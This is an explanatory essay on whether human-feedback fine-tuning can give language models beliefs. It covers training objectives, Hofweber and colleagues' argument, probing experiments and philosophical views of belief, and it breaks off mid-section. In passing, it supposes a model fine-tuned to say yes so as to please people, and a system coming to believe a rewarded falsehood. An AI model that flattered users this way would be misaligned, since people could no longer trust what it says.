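# Human feedback training, truth as a goal, and belief in language models

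## How language models are trained on text and on human ratings

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes what text is likely to follow. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude by training such a network first on an enormous body of existing writing, then on judgments about the model's own answers. These chatbots answer questions fluently and often correctly, but philosophers disagree about whether they believe anything. On one common view, a belief is a state that is supposed to be true, and a system trained only to continue text seems to have no such states. Thomas Hofweber and his co-authors argue that the second stage of training can produce them. Judging their argument requires knowing what each stage changes in a model and what it rewards.

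### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) use the prompt "New Orleans is in", for which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one. To produce longer text, the software picks a token with a relatively high probability, adds it to the prompt and runs the model again.

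The model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through many layers, each of which changes it. Attention, a mechanism in each layer, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector for "in" comes to carry information about "New" and "Orleans". The model computes its prediction from the last token's vector at the last layer. What each layer does to the vectors depends on the weights, the numerical strengths of the connections in the network.

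Pre-training, the first stage, sets those weights. A training program feeds the model the opening of a passage, checks which token came next, and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. According to Millière and Buckner's *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), the training text often contains trillions of words from websites, books and articles.

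The target at every step is whatever the writer of the passage wrote. If the writer was mistaken, training adjusts the weights toward predicting the mistake. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) mention in *Truthful AI* that OpenAI's GPT-3 would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. A model may still have to keep track of facts to predict well, but the loss measures only how well its predictions match the text.

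Pre-training produces a base model, which mainly continues text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base model Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Both models named the right president, so the fact was available before the later training, which changed how the model responded.

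### Human feedback training, step by step

Fine-tuning is any training that adjusts a pre-trained model toward a further objective. Developers usually start by training the model on example questions with good answers, using the same loss as in pre-training. Human feedback training (RLHF, for "reinforcement learning from human feedback") comes next and uses data on which of several answers a person preferred. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the method to work from 2017 on Atari games and simulated robots. For language models, the recipe that Lambert treats as canonical comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

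The model first writes several answers to the same prompt, and a rater then ranks them. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and showed them four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking yields many pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine. Comparing answers also suits raters, because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

Raters cannot score every answer that a model gives during training. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, *r*. The scores have to predict the raters' choices, and the standard formula for this, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

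$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of *r*(*A*) minus *r*(*B*). If *A* scores 1 more than *B*, the probability that a rater prefers *A* is 1/(1 + *e*⁻¹), which is about 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 100 to every score would not change the predictions. A high reward therefore means only that raters would probably choose that answer over others with lower scores.

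Fitting the reward model works much like pre-training. For each comparison, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. If the reward model scores *A* 1 point higher than *B*, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose *A* and 1.31 when the rater chose *B*. The training program adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce these losses, but they can fall only so far because raters disagree. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, and when Ouyang and colleagues tested reward models on raters whose choices were not used in the fitting, the models predicted those raters' choices about 70% of the time.

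Then the language model itself changes. It answers a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the language model's weights so that answers with high scores become more probable. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] \; - \; \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where *x* is a prompt, *y* an answer, π the model in training and π<sub>ref</sub> the model as it stood at the start. The expected reward, 𝔼[*r*(*x*, *y*)], is the average score of the answers that the model gives. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point: it averages, over the new model's answers, the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. The number β sets the price of drift. With β at 0.1, say, an answer that has become ten times as probable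 as it was loses 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, from its score.

Developers include the penalty because the reward model only approximates the raters' judgements. Without the penalty, training would favour outputs that the reward model mistakenly scores highly. Ouyang and colleagues also trained InstructGPT to predict ordinary pre-training text, because it had become worse at some standard language tasks without this training.

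### Where truth enters

The comparison formula contains two scores, and the fine-tuning objective contains a score and a distance, so neither has a term for truth. If raters had consistently preferred answers with more vowels, the same formulas would have trained the model to write answers with more vowels. Truth affects the formulas only through the ratings, when a rater prefers one answer to another because it is true.

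To collect the ratings used in training, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to consider whether an answer was truthful but to give priority to helpfulness. For the final evaluations, they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

A comparison can also reward a false answer when the rater makes no mistake. Suppose a rater sees two answers about when the *Titanic* sank, 1911 and 1850. The rater sensibly prefers 1911, which is only a year off, and the score of a false answer goes up. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in preference data is often only better than the alternatives, and that sometimes every answer is wrong.

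Training on human ratings still improved truthfulness somewhat. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only information from the source text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The gains were smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions likely to make a model repeat popular errors, and the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Measuring how well raters notice falsehoods requires experiments on the raters themselves.

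Human ratings are now one source of reward among several. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists two others. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers write a rubric of explicit criteria, have another language model judge the answer on each one, and combine the verdicts into one number. Here, a "world-checked" reward is one that comes from a reference answer, a proof, a test or a source instead of a rater's opinion. A reward from the program's check is world-checked, but one from a rubric need not be, since the judging model's verdict may be another opinion.

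Laboratories report combining several training methods. According to Lambert's account of DeepSeek's report on R1, a reasoning model from 2025, the company trained it at length on reasoning problems with checkable answers, and in the last stage combined those rewards with reward models for general preferences. Several newer recipes train specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning in separate fields, then teach their skills to one final model. Xiaomi's recipe for MiMo-V2-Flash was the first of these to appear in a technical report. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) cites 2026 reports from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as signs that rubrics, model judges and programmatic checks all have a place in large-scale training. Developers of the most complex models do not publish their full recipes, and Lambert describes the balance between human and model-generated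 preference data in the latest ones as unknown. The reward for correctness can be calculated when a problem has a reference answer, but for most open questions it still depends on the judgment of a person or another model.

### What goes on inside the model

Every reward described so far is given for a model's outputs, whereas a belief, if a model has any, would be inside the model. An internal state is a pattern of activation or weights that affects the model's output, such as the vector for "in" at some middle layer in the New Orleans example. An internal state is representational if it presents the world as being a certain way, so that it can be accurate or inaccurate. Most internal states may not be representational.

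Millière and Buckner explain that philosophers commonly set three conditions for a state to represent something: the state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to get the thing wrong. The third condition is the hard one to explain. Some neural state in a frog responds to flies and occasionally to a bee. If the state represents whatever triggers it, then it represents flies-or-bees and is never wrong. Responding to the bee is a mistake only if the state is supposed to respond to flies, which depends on its function, meaning what it is for rather than what it happens to do.

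Experiments can test whether a model contains a piece of information and whether it uses it. For example, a model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", although the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether the model keeps track of the subject's number, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts "singular" or "plural" from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain that information. To test whether the model uses it, researchers erase it from the activations. In one such experiment, this made the model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

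Millière and Buckner describe a further check for cases where a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If the probe detects "plural" in the model's internal state at that moment, and shifting the state toward "singular" corrects the verb, then the state was probably misrepresenting the subject. This conclusion rests on the assumption that the state ought to match the subject's number, which no probe can establish.

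Belief would require a state that concerns whether a sentence is true, not just a fact about the sentence such as its grammatical number. Herrmann and Levinstein would look for a model that internally tags a sentence as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and uses the tag to work out what to output. They take seriously the hypothesis that language models do this, but accept that it may be false.

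Evans and colleagues distinguish truthfulness from honesty, which everyday speech tends to conflate. They call a system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. In their example, a company spokesperson tells the public something that she believes but other staff know to be false, so she is honest but her statement is untruthful. Someone can also be dishonest while saying something true. For example, a man who thinks the last train has gone might try to waste a stranger's evening by saying there is one more, when in fact there is.

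Checking whether an output is truthful means comparing it with the world, but checking whether it is honest requires knowing what the speaker believes. Ouyang and colleagues wanted InstructGPT to be honest, but they saw no way to infer the beliefs of "a big black box", so they measured truthfulness instead.

Evans and colleagues also see a danger in rewarding honesty without truthfulness. If training rewards a system both for stating a particular falsehood and for stating what it believes, the system can earn both rewards by coming to believe the falsehood. This scenario assumes that rewarding a system's statements can change its beliefs. The argument about fine-tuning and belief needs a similar assumption, that rewarding true statements can lead a system to believe them.

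Can fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers turn some of a model's internal states into states that are supposed to be true, and so into beliefs? Can it still do this when many of the rewards come from people, who favour answers that seem true to them?

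## The argument that fine-tuning for truthfulness can create beliefs

Hofweber and his co-authors came to their 2024 argument by asking whether a language model that gives contradictory answers is irrational. A person who believes both that a shop is open and that it is closed is being irrational. The same criticism applies to a model only if it has beliefs, so they began by asking whether a model could have any.

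### Information, imagination and belief

Language models contain a great deal of information about the world, but so does a dictionary, and nobody thinks a dictionary believes anything. Hofweber and his co-authors make the point more forcefully with animal tracks in the snow, which someone can examine to find out which animals have been there, even though the snow itself doesn't know.

Even if a model's internal states represent the world as being a certain way, rather than only carrying information about it, they might not be beliefs. People have many representational states that aren't beliefs, such as imaginings. Someone can falsely imagine that she is the head chef at a French restaurant without anything being wrong. If she believes it, something is wrong, even if the belief makes her more confident in the kitchen.

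An imagining and a belief can have exactly the same content. They differ in their standard of correctness, which is what a state must achieve to avoid being defective as the kind of state it is. A false belief is defective as a belief, even if it is useful.

### The argument in five premises

Hofweber and his co-authors present their reasoning in continuous prose. Laid out in steps, it runs:

1. A state is a belief only if truth is part of its standard of correctness.
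2. What training selects a model's internal states for determines what those states are supposed to do, and so their standard of correctness.
3. Pre-training selects internal states only for helping the model to predict text.
4. Human feedback training can reward truthful answers.
5. Internal states that training selects for contributing to truthful answers thereby acquire truth as part of their own standard of correctness.

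Therefore, a fine-tuned model can have beliefs.

The first three premises lead to a negative result about base models. Suppose the training text usually follows "If you break a mirror, you will have" with "seven years of bad luck". An internal state that leads a base model to produce the same words may falsely represent broken mirrors as unlucky, but its falsity is no defect as long as it helps to predict the text. Hofweber and his co-authors say that even if a model predicts text by building up an accurate picture of the world, the accuracy matters only as a means to better predictions.

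Human feedback training changes the function of a model's internal states. Raters can reward answers for being helpful, concise or elegant, but also for being true. Suppose a model is asked what happens if you break a mirror, and raters regularly prefer "Nothing in particular will happen" to "You will have seven years of bad luck." Training then makes the superstitious answer less likely, and the internal states that still influence the model's answers do so partly because they lead to true ones. If one of these states still represents broken mirrors as unlucky, it is failing at part of its new function.

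Premises 2 and 5 both rely on an inference from what a process selects for to what its products are supposed to do. Premise 5 also relies on an inference from the model's answers to states inside the model, although raters see only the answers. Both inferences require a theory of how training could give a state a function.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Even if every belief has truth in its standard of correctness (premise 1), other states, such as guesses, can have truth in theirs. Someone who guesses that a jar holds 400 sweets is wrong if it holds 500, but she need not have believed that it held 400. Most philosophers would expect a belief to do more than a guess, such as last for a while and guide what the person says and does. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, that some of the model's internal states already have whatever else belief requires.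 Without it, the argument answers one objection to belief in language models but doesn't establish that fine-tuning is enough to produce beliefs.

### What the word "can" leaves open

Even with the gap filled, the conclusion is only that a suitably fine-tuned model can have beliefs. Whether the argument applies to a particular model depends on whether the ratings used to train it favoured true answers, and how consistently they did. If a company used human feedback only to train a model to write better limericks, the argument would give no reason to think that the model had acquired any beliefs.

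Hofweber and his co-authors are less careful at the end of their paper, where they say that models fine-tuned with human feedback are fine-tuned for truthfulness, as though the method guaranteed it. Their argument doesn't support this. The raters who trained InstructGPT, for instance, were told to put helpfulness before truthfulness. They may well have rewarded truth too, but finding out requires evidence about the raters.

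The authors themselves raise the more basic doubt that human feedback may connect a model only to what raters believe to be true. If a rater thinks that the capital of Australia is Sydney, she will prefer "Sydney" to "Canberra", and the reward model will learn from her choice in the same way as it learns from a correct one. If so, the internal states that training selects are supposed to match the raters' opinions. A state that leads to the answer "Sydney" is then working as it should, and on premise 1 it wouldn't be a belief.

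Hofweber and his co-authors leave this doubt unresolved. They accept that it is unclear what exactly gives an internal state truth as its standard of correctness. They add that human perception raises a similar problem, since it may connect people only to how the world appears. The comparison matters to them because they propose two other ways for a model to acquire beliefs: through perception, such as from a camera, and through pre-training on text that developers have chosen for its truth.

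### Whether internal states represent anything

The argument explicitly assumes, without defending it, that some internal states represent the world. Herrmann and Levinstein give the usual reason for this assumption. Language models are very good at predicting text and producing text that people want, and a standard explanation is that they represent certain features of the world and use those representations to work out what to write.

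Experiments give some support to this explanation. In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) used probes to look for truth in models' activations. Shifting the activations along the directions the probes found reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied material also found directions for truth that generalised across subjects, although the models' coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single attention heads, the units that run in parallel within a layer's attention mechanism.

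Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs on some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by the role it plays in a system, including its effects on behaviour. Changing a state and watching how behaviour changes gives good evidence of what the state does, but Hofweber and his co-authors also need to know what it is supposed to do.

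Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the picture of models as systems that represent and believe things. Their conclusion concerns the text that models produce, but one of their premises concerns the models themselves. They argue that words get their meaning from the intentions and other attitudes of whoever uses them, and that language models don't have the attitudes required. ("Attitudes" here is the philosophers' term for states such as believing, wanting and intending.)

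Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the role of intentions with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is actually a sports bat, as everyone else can see. Her listeners naturally take her to mean the sports equipment, which would make her sentence true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said is false, because she meant the animal. If they are right, her intention matters more to what she said than the most reasonable interpretation of her words.

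They find the same dependence in words that nobody would call ambiguous. A five-year-old who is 130 cm tall is "quite tall" if the speaker is comparing him with other boys his age, but short if the comparison is with people in general. They extend the point to every word, because sounds and marks have no meaning in themselves and different communities use them differently. In Britain, for example, "boot" can mean the luggage space of a car, but in Canada it means footwear. On their view, a speaker's intentions help determine which community's conventions apply.

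The claim that models lack such intentions rests partly on how they learn. Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that a system trained only on text has no information about the things words refer to, so it cannot intend to refer to them.

If all this is right, the argument about fine-tuning fails before we even consider the model's internal states, because a meaningless answer is neither true nor false, so raters cannot reward it for being true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can acquire true beliefs, and even knowledge, from what models write, and this suggests a way around the difficulty. A rater who reads an answer as ordinary English can favour text that would be true if a person had written it, and training can select internal states for producing such text.

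The claim that models lack attitudes is harder to answer, because the argument about fine-tuning also needs the internal states to represent something. A reply might start from the ratings, which provide information beyond the text. A rater who has been to Canberra chooses between answers partly because of what she found there. It is far from obvious that such limited contact with the world could make an internal state represent Canberra, and Hofweber and his co-authors don't try to show that it could. In their survey, Millière and Buckner list both representation and attitudes among the subjects on which philosophers remain deeply divided. Whatever raters reward, anyone who sides with Hattiangadi and Schoubye about models' attitudes will reject the argument at this point.

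### Why a model with beliefs ought to be consistent

Hofweber and his co-authors think it matters whether models can have beliefs, because norms of coherence would then apply to them. These norms require a thinker's beliefs to fit together. For example, a thinker should not believe both a claim and its negation.

Demanding consistency of a language model may seem odd, because text from the internet is full of contradictions and a model that learned it faithfully would reproduce them. People's evidence often conflicts too, but they are trying to represent the world, which contains no contradictions.

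Hofweber and his co-authors agree that the demand for consistency makes no sense for a base model, which they call "arational" (neither rational nor irrational). Fine-tuning for truthfulness changes this by making truth the standard of correctness for the model's beliefs. A claim and its negation cannot both be true, so a model that believes both has at least one belief that fails this standard. The demand for consistency therefore follows from the standard of truth.

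Beliefs also come in degrees. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly someone believes a claim. A model's probabilities aren't credences as they stand, because they attach to tokens rather than to claims. The authors' way of converting them is to put the question "Is it the case that *p*?" to the model and look at how likely it is to say yes:

$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

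Here *as*(*p*) is the total probability of replies that assent, such as "yes" and "sure", and *ds*(*p*) is the total probability of replies that dissent. Suppose a model gives 0.56 to assent, 0.24 to dissent and 0.20 to evasions, such as saying an AI cannot discuss the matter. Its credence in *p* is 0.56/(0.56 + 0.24), or 0.7. Dividing by the total for assent and dissent keeps evasions from lowering the credence.

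This method measures belief by what a model is likely to say, and the result is called revealed belief. The method isn't designed to account for lying. If fine-tuning taught a model to say yes in order to please people, the formula would give it high credences in whatever they wanted to hear. To find out whether a model is honest, researchers would need other evidence of its beliefs, such as probes of its internal states.

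### The accuracy argument

The formula doesn't require a model's credences in *p* and not-*p* to add up to 1. Suppose it gives the same model a credence of 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. Probabilism holds that credences ought to obey the laws of probability, so a model with a credence of 0.7 in *p* should have a credence of 0.3 in not-*p*. Why should it matter that this model breaks that rule?

Hofweber and his co-authors answer with an argument about accuracy. If truth is the goal, a credence in a true claim should be close to 1 and a credence in a false claim close to 0. The Brier score measures inaccuracy by squaring the difference between each credence and its ideal value, 1 or 0, and adding the results, so a lower score is better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.7 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. If *p* is true, its score is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.45. If *p* is false, its score is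 (0 − 0.7)² + (1 − 0.6)² = 0.65.

Now take 0.15 off each credence, which leaves 0.55 in *p* and 0.45 in not-*p*. These add up to 1, and they score better whether *p* is true or false:

| Credences in *p* and not-*p* | Score if *p* is true | Score if *p* is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |

The second pair would therefore have made the model more accurate whether or not *p* is true. No other pair is more accurate than 0.55 and 0.45 in both cases. Raising one credence and lowering the other by the same amount improves the score in one case and worsens it in the other, and moving the total away from 1 adds to the error. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey them and are more accurate no matter which propositions are true.

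The calculation applies to any two numbers, but it is a criticism only of a system whose credences are supposed to be accurate. A base model might arrive at 0.7 and 0.6 because its training text often affirms *p* and often denies it, and those numbers could be exactly right for a model meant to predict text. The case for holding a fine-tuned model to probabilism therefore depends on the earlier claim that fine-tuning can make truth part of what its internal states are supposed to achieve.

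### Breaking a norm that applies

A model can be subject to these norms and still break them, as people often do. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reviews experiments in which language models broke norms of rationality. When GPT-3.5 was asked to choose what to buy within a budget, its choices mostly, but not always, satisfied economists' axioms for consistent choice. Other researchers found smaller departures from rational choice in later generations of models. Models also failed to apply Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences given new evidence, but did far better after training on the predictions of a system that follows it.

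The norms could still apply despite these failures. Perfect consistency wouldn't show that they apply, since a base model trained on perfectly consistent text might be consistent too.

Hofweber and his co-authors apply only some of the norms of human rationality to language models. They doubt that Bayes' rule applies to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. Developers can change what a model believes by fine-tuning it or editing its weights directly, but the model isn't then responding to reasons. The norm of consistency still applies after such a change. If developers edited a model with beliefs so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it should no longer believe that the tower is in Paris.

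Contradictory answers from a fine-tuned model are hard to interpret because pre-training required the model to learn text that contradicts itself, while fine-tuning for truthfulness requires it to be consistent. A contradiction may be a failure of rationality, or it may be what the model correctly learned from its training text. To tell which, researchers would have to control how much that text contradicts itself, which is impossible with the vast collections used to train commercial models.

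Hase, Hofweber and colleagues therefore trained a new model from scratch on partly artificial text whose coherence they could control. The model's probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the text was. Hofweber and his co-authors take this largely as a sign that norms of rationality affect models, but a model that had simply learned its text well would presumably show the same pattern.

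## Whether a belief must have truth as its standard

When people call a belief wrong, they usually mean that it is false. Steglich-Petersen (2014) treats it as a platitude that we judge beliefs correct or incorrect by whether they are true. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues go further in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024), where premise 1 of their argument makes this standard a condition of being a belief.

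Philosophers often say that "belief aims at truth". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Aim of Belief* lists several readings of this slogan. The aim might be something the believer intends, a function of her cognitive processes, a norm about what she may believe, or a value that true beliefs have. A machine could satisfy some of these readings more easily than others.

### Williams on believing at will

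The slogan goes back to a 1973 paper by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who asked why nobody can decide to believe something. He thought the nature of belief rules this out, whereas our inability to blush at will is just a fact about human beings. Suppose Anna could decide to believe that it is sunny, whatever the weather. Beforehand, she could hardly think of the state she was about to acquire as a belief, since she would be choosing it without regard to whether it was true. Afterwards, she couldn't both take it to be sunny and know that she had chosen this view regardless of the weather.

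Nearly everyone accepts that people can bring themselves to believe things indirectly. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a philosophy course handout, mentions hypnotism and Pascal's advice to spend time with believers and go to mass. Editing a model's weights to change what it believes is more like hypnotism than like Anna's decision, so Williams's argument is no reason to deny that the result is a belief.

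Williams meant less by the slogan "beliefs aim at truth" than many later philosophers do. He meant that beliefs can be true or false, that believing something is the same as believing it to be true, and that saying "I believe it's raining" is a qualified way of asserting that it is raining. The handout points out that the first two points also hold for imagining and supposing. Hofweber and his co-authors cite Williams on belief and truth, but none of Williams's three points implies that a state must have truth as its standard of correctness to be a belief.

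Williams also considered a machine whose states could be true or false and could be based on evidence, and which expressed those states in assertions. It had no will, so it could never choose to assert something insincerely. He was willing to credit it with a basic kind of knowledge, but not with even a basic kind of belief. On this view, training a model to give truthful answers wouldn't give it beliefs, because it would still need to be capable of insincerity. Language models write false sentences when a user asks for a story, but that isn't the same as choosing to mislead someone.

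### How evidence regulates belief

In *Doxastic Deliberation*, Shah and Velleman (2005) start from what belief has in common with other states. Believing, assuming and imagining that a bridge is safe all involve regarding it as true that the bridge is safe, which they call "acceptance". Any of these states can lead someone to act as if the bridge were safe, so Shah and Velleman look for the difference in how people form, revise and abandon them.

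People adopt assumptions because they are useful in an argument or inquiry. To prove that the square root of 2 is irrational, a mathematician assumes that it is rational and derives a contradiction. The assumption is useful even though it is false. Beliefs, by contrast, form and change in response to evidence and reasoning, which tend to lead to the truth. Shah and Velleman call this being "regulated for truth".

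Shah and Velleman allow any mechanism that tracks truth to regulate a belief, even if the believer isn't trying to reach the truth, because perception produces beliefs without any such intention. A machine could have such a mechanism, and if raters reliably notice falsehoods, human feedback training is itself one, at least to some extent. But regulation includes revising and abandoning a belief as well as forming it, and developers usually leave a model's weights fixed once training is over. If a model has learned that a shop closes at six and a user pastes in the new opening hours, it therefore matters on Shah and Velleman's account whether anything in the model changes.

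Velleman earlier argued that a belief's standard of correctness comes from how the belief is regulated. He gave up this view after Shah objected that the standard a state should meet doesn't necessarily depend on how the state is regulated. The same objection could undermine premises 2 and 5 of the fine-tuning argument, which rely on a similar inference from training.

On Shah and Velleman's joint account, therefore, a belief is an acceptance that is regulated for truth and is also subject to a separate standard, on which it is correct if and only if it is true. They add the standard to explain what they call transparency. A juror who asks herself whether to believe a witness soon finds herself asking whether what he said is true, and whether believing him would be pleasant is irrelevant. By contrast, finding out whether something is true doesn't settle whether to assume or imagine it.

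This is hard to explain by regulation alone. If beliefs had to respond only to evidence, wishful beliefs would be impossible. Requiring them to respond to evidence only to some extent would allow wishful beliefs, but it would also let the juror treat truth as one consideration among several. Shah and Velleman therefore require only the weaker regulation and explain transparency by the standard of truth. A juror who asks whether to *believe* the witness is already using the concept of belief, which includes that standard.

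### Truth as a norm, or only as an aim

The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood takes the slogan as a metaphor, remarking that beliefs "are not little archers". He proposes, roughly, that a belief is correct if and only if the proposition believed is true. "Correct" here means more than "true". Fassio (2011) quotes him as saying that someone in a correct mental state has got things right. Fassio himself compares this to a song, which a singer performs correctly only if the notes follow a certain sequence.

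Wedgwood's norm applies to the state of belief itself, so to have beliefs a machine would need states to which the norm actually applied. In a 2003 paper, Shah instead placed the norm in the *concept* of belief, so that anyone who uses the concept accepts that, in some sense, one ought to believe something only if it is true. On Shah's view, anyone who says that a model believes something is committed to holding the model's state to the standard of truth, whether or not the model has the concept of belief.

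Shah and Velleman also conclude that whether to apply the norm isn't always a factual question. They imagine a philosopher who has long thought of a colleague as an adversary, a view that has survived some chances to prove it wrong. The view could be a belief or a useful fantasy that motivates his work. They think that no further fact would settle which it is, and that he has to decide whether to hold it to the standard of truth. If they are right, researchers could learn everything about how training and evidence affect a model's internal state and still have to decide whether to hold that state to the standard of truth. Shah and Velleman add that people find it hard not to apply the standard to a state they regard as regulated for truth, so evidence of such regulation in a model would still be relevant to that decision.

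Steglich-Petersen thinks an aim can explain transparency without a norm. On his view, believing something involves aiming to believe it truly, or at least some process below the level of intention that plays the same role. He compares belief with concealment. Someone who hides a key under a stone must be trying to keep others from finding it, so the question of whether to hide it there leads directly to the question of whether anyone would look there, and no special norm of hiding is needed to explain this. He also argues that fairly weak versions of the truth aim are enough to explain transparency.

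If he is right, a false belief fails the way a shot fails when it misses its target. To have beliefs, a language model would need to aim at truth, or have a process that served as that aim. Rewarding truthful answers might produce this, but training a system toward a goal doesn't guarantee that it acquires the goal.

Hofweber and his co-authors instead derive the standard from what training selects internal states to do. Their argument best fits teleo-functionalism, which Schnurr (2017) lists in *The Unruly Mind* as one of four versions of the view that belief is essentially normative. Teleo-functionalists use a state's function to explain what it should do, so they need neither a believer with intentions nor an observer who decides to apply a norm.

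### Guesses, a lawyer's premise and wishful thinking

Not everything that guides behaviour is a belief. A defence lawyer may argue and plan throughout a trial on the premise that her client is innocent, while privately thinking him guilty. The truth standard explains why this premise isn't a belief, since she hasn't made a mistake in adopting it even if he is guilty. But her behaviour outside court would also distinguish it from a belief, since she might refuse to lend him money or bet on his innocence.

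Similarly, a developer might tell a chatbot to play a hotel receptionist in 1920, and the chatbot may rely on that date throughout the conversation. The actual year is different, but that doesn't make the state that represents the year as 1920 defective. So a state that guides answers need not be a belief, even in a model fine-tuned for truthfulness.

Truth can also matter to a state less strictly than it matters to belief. Shah and Velleman describe someone who adds up a long column of numbers and gets 1,234. She thinks this is the total but treats it as a hypothesis until she has checked her addition. Holding a false hypothesis isn't a mistake until its falsity becomes evident, because people often have to try out false hypotheses to find the truth. Fine-tuning might likewise make truth matter to a model's states without giving them the stricter standard of belief.

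Wishful thinking shows that a belief can have truth as its standard even when something other than evidence keeps it in place. Suppose a father is convinced that his son didn't steal some money, mainly because he can't bear to think otherwise. He surely believes it, and if the son did steal the money, the father's belief is mistaken. Likewise, an internal state that survives fine-tuning partly because it leads to answers that raters like could still be a belief, provided that truth is its standard.

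Suppose the father also starts locking his wallet in a drawer. He may believe that his son is innocent, or he may be deceiving himself about what he believes. The truth standard doesn't help us decide which, because it would apply to either belief. The best evidence is what he says and does over time, and it may show that he has no settled belief either way.

### Could a large reward outweigh the aim of belief?

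Owens (2003), in *Does belief have an aim?*, argues that belief doesn't behave like something with an aim. A person who makes a guess, for example, aims at truth if her purpose is to guess something only if it is true. Like any aim, this one competes with her other aims. In one of Owens's examples, a quiz offers $1 million for correctly stating the world's population. A contestant with no idea of the answer should still guess, because she can't win without answering, and even a 0.1% chance of winning is worth $1,000 on average.

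The prize gives her no reason to believe her answer, and a reasonable person in her position wouldn't form a belief. But if avoiding error were an aim she could weigh against her other aims, she ought to form one, because no sane person cares more about avoiding one false belief about population than about a 0.1% chance of $1 million.

Owens doubts that anyone can separate the intellectual goals of belief, such as avoiding error and having views on many subjects, from practical concerns. How much evidence people want before making up their minds depends partly on how important the question is to them. But they can't make themselves believe something by reflecting on the question's importance. A contestant who is running out of time can get herself to guess by telling herself that she has enough evidence and must answer now, but she can't get herself to believe something that way.

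Steglich-Petersen replies that the aim of belief does compete with other aims in a wider range of situations, such as when people decide whether to form a view on a matter at all. The philosophers Ema Sullivan-Bissett and Paul Noordhof defended Owens, objecting that Steglich-Petersen's reply uses a different conception of the aim from Owens's. Steglich-Petersen answered them in *Weighing the Aim of Belief Again*. Owens has another defence, because he distinguishes forming a belief from inquiry, which includes gathering evidence and thinking about it. People certainly weigh the time and effort that inquiry takes, but that doesn't show that they weigh the aim of belief once they have the evidence.

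Owens's objection doesn't count against Premise 1, since he accepts that truth may be belief's standard of correctness. He points out that a standard doesn't require a matching aim. For example, a liar's false assertion is incorrect even though the liar aims to say something false. If Owens is right, however, the claim that belief aims at truth doesn't explain where the standard comes from.

His contrast between guessing and believing also raises a difficulty for human feedback training, where truth competes with helpfulness and style much as it competes with other goals in guessing. Hofweber and his co-authors could reply that even if a state was selected through a trade-off, that trade-off needn't be part of the state's purpose. Natural selection presumably balanced sharp eyesight against the energy it requires, but blurred vision is still a failure of sight.

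### Can anyone follow a norm of truth?

The philosophers Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss deny that belief is constituted by norms. They argue that a norm of truth couldn't guide anyone. Suppose someone wants to follow the rule "believe that the museum is open only if it is open". She first has to find out whether it is open, and by then she already has a belief about it, so the rule can't help her form one.

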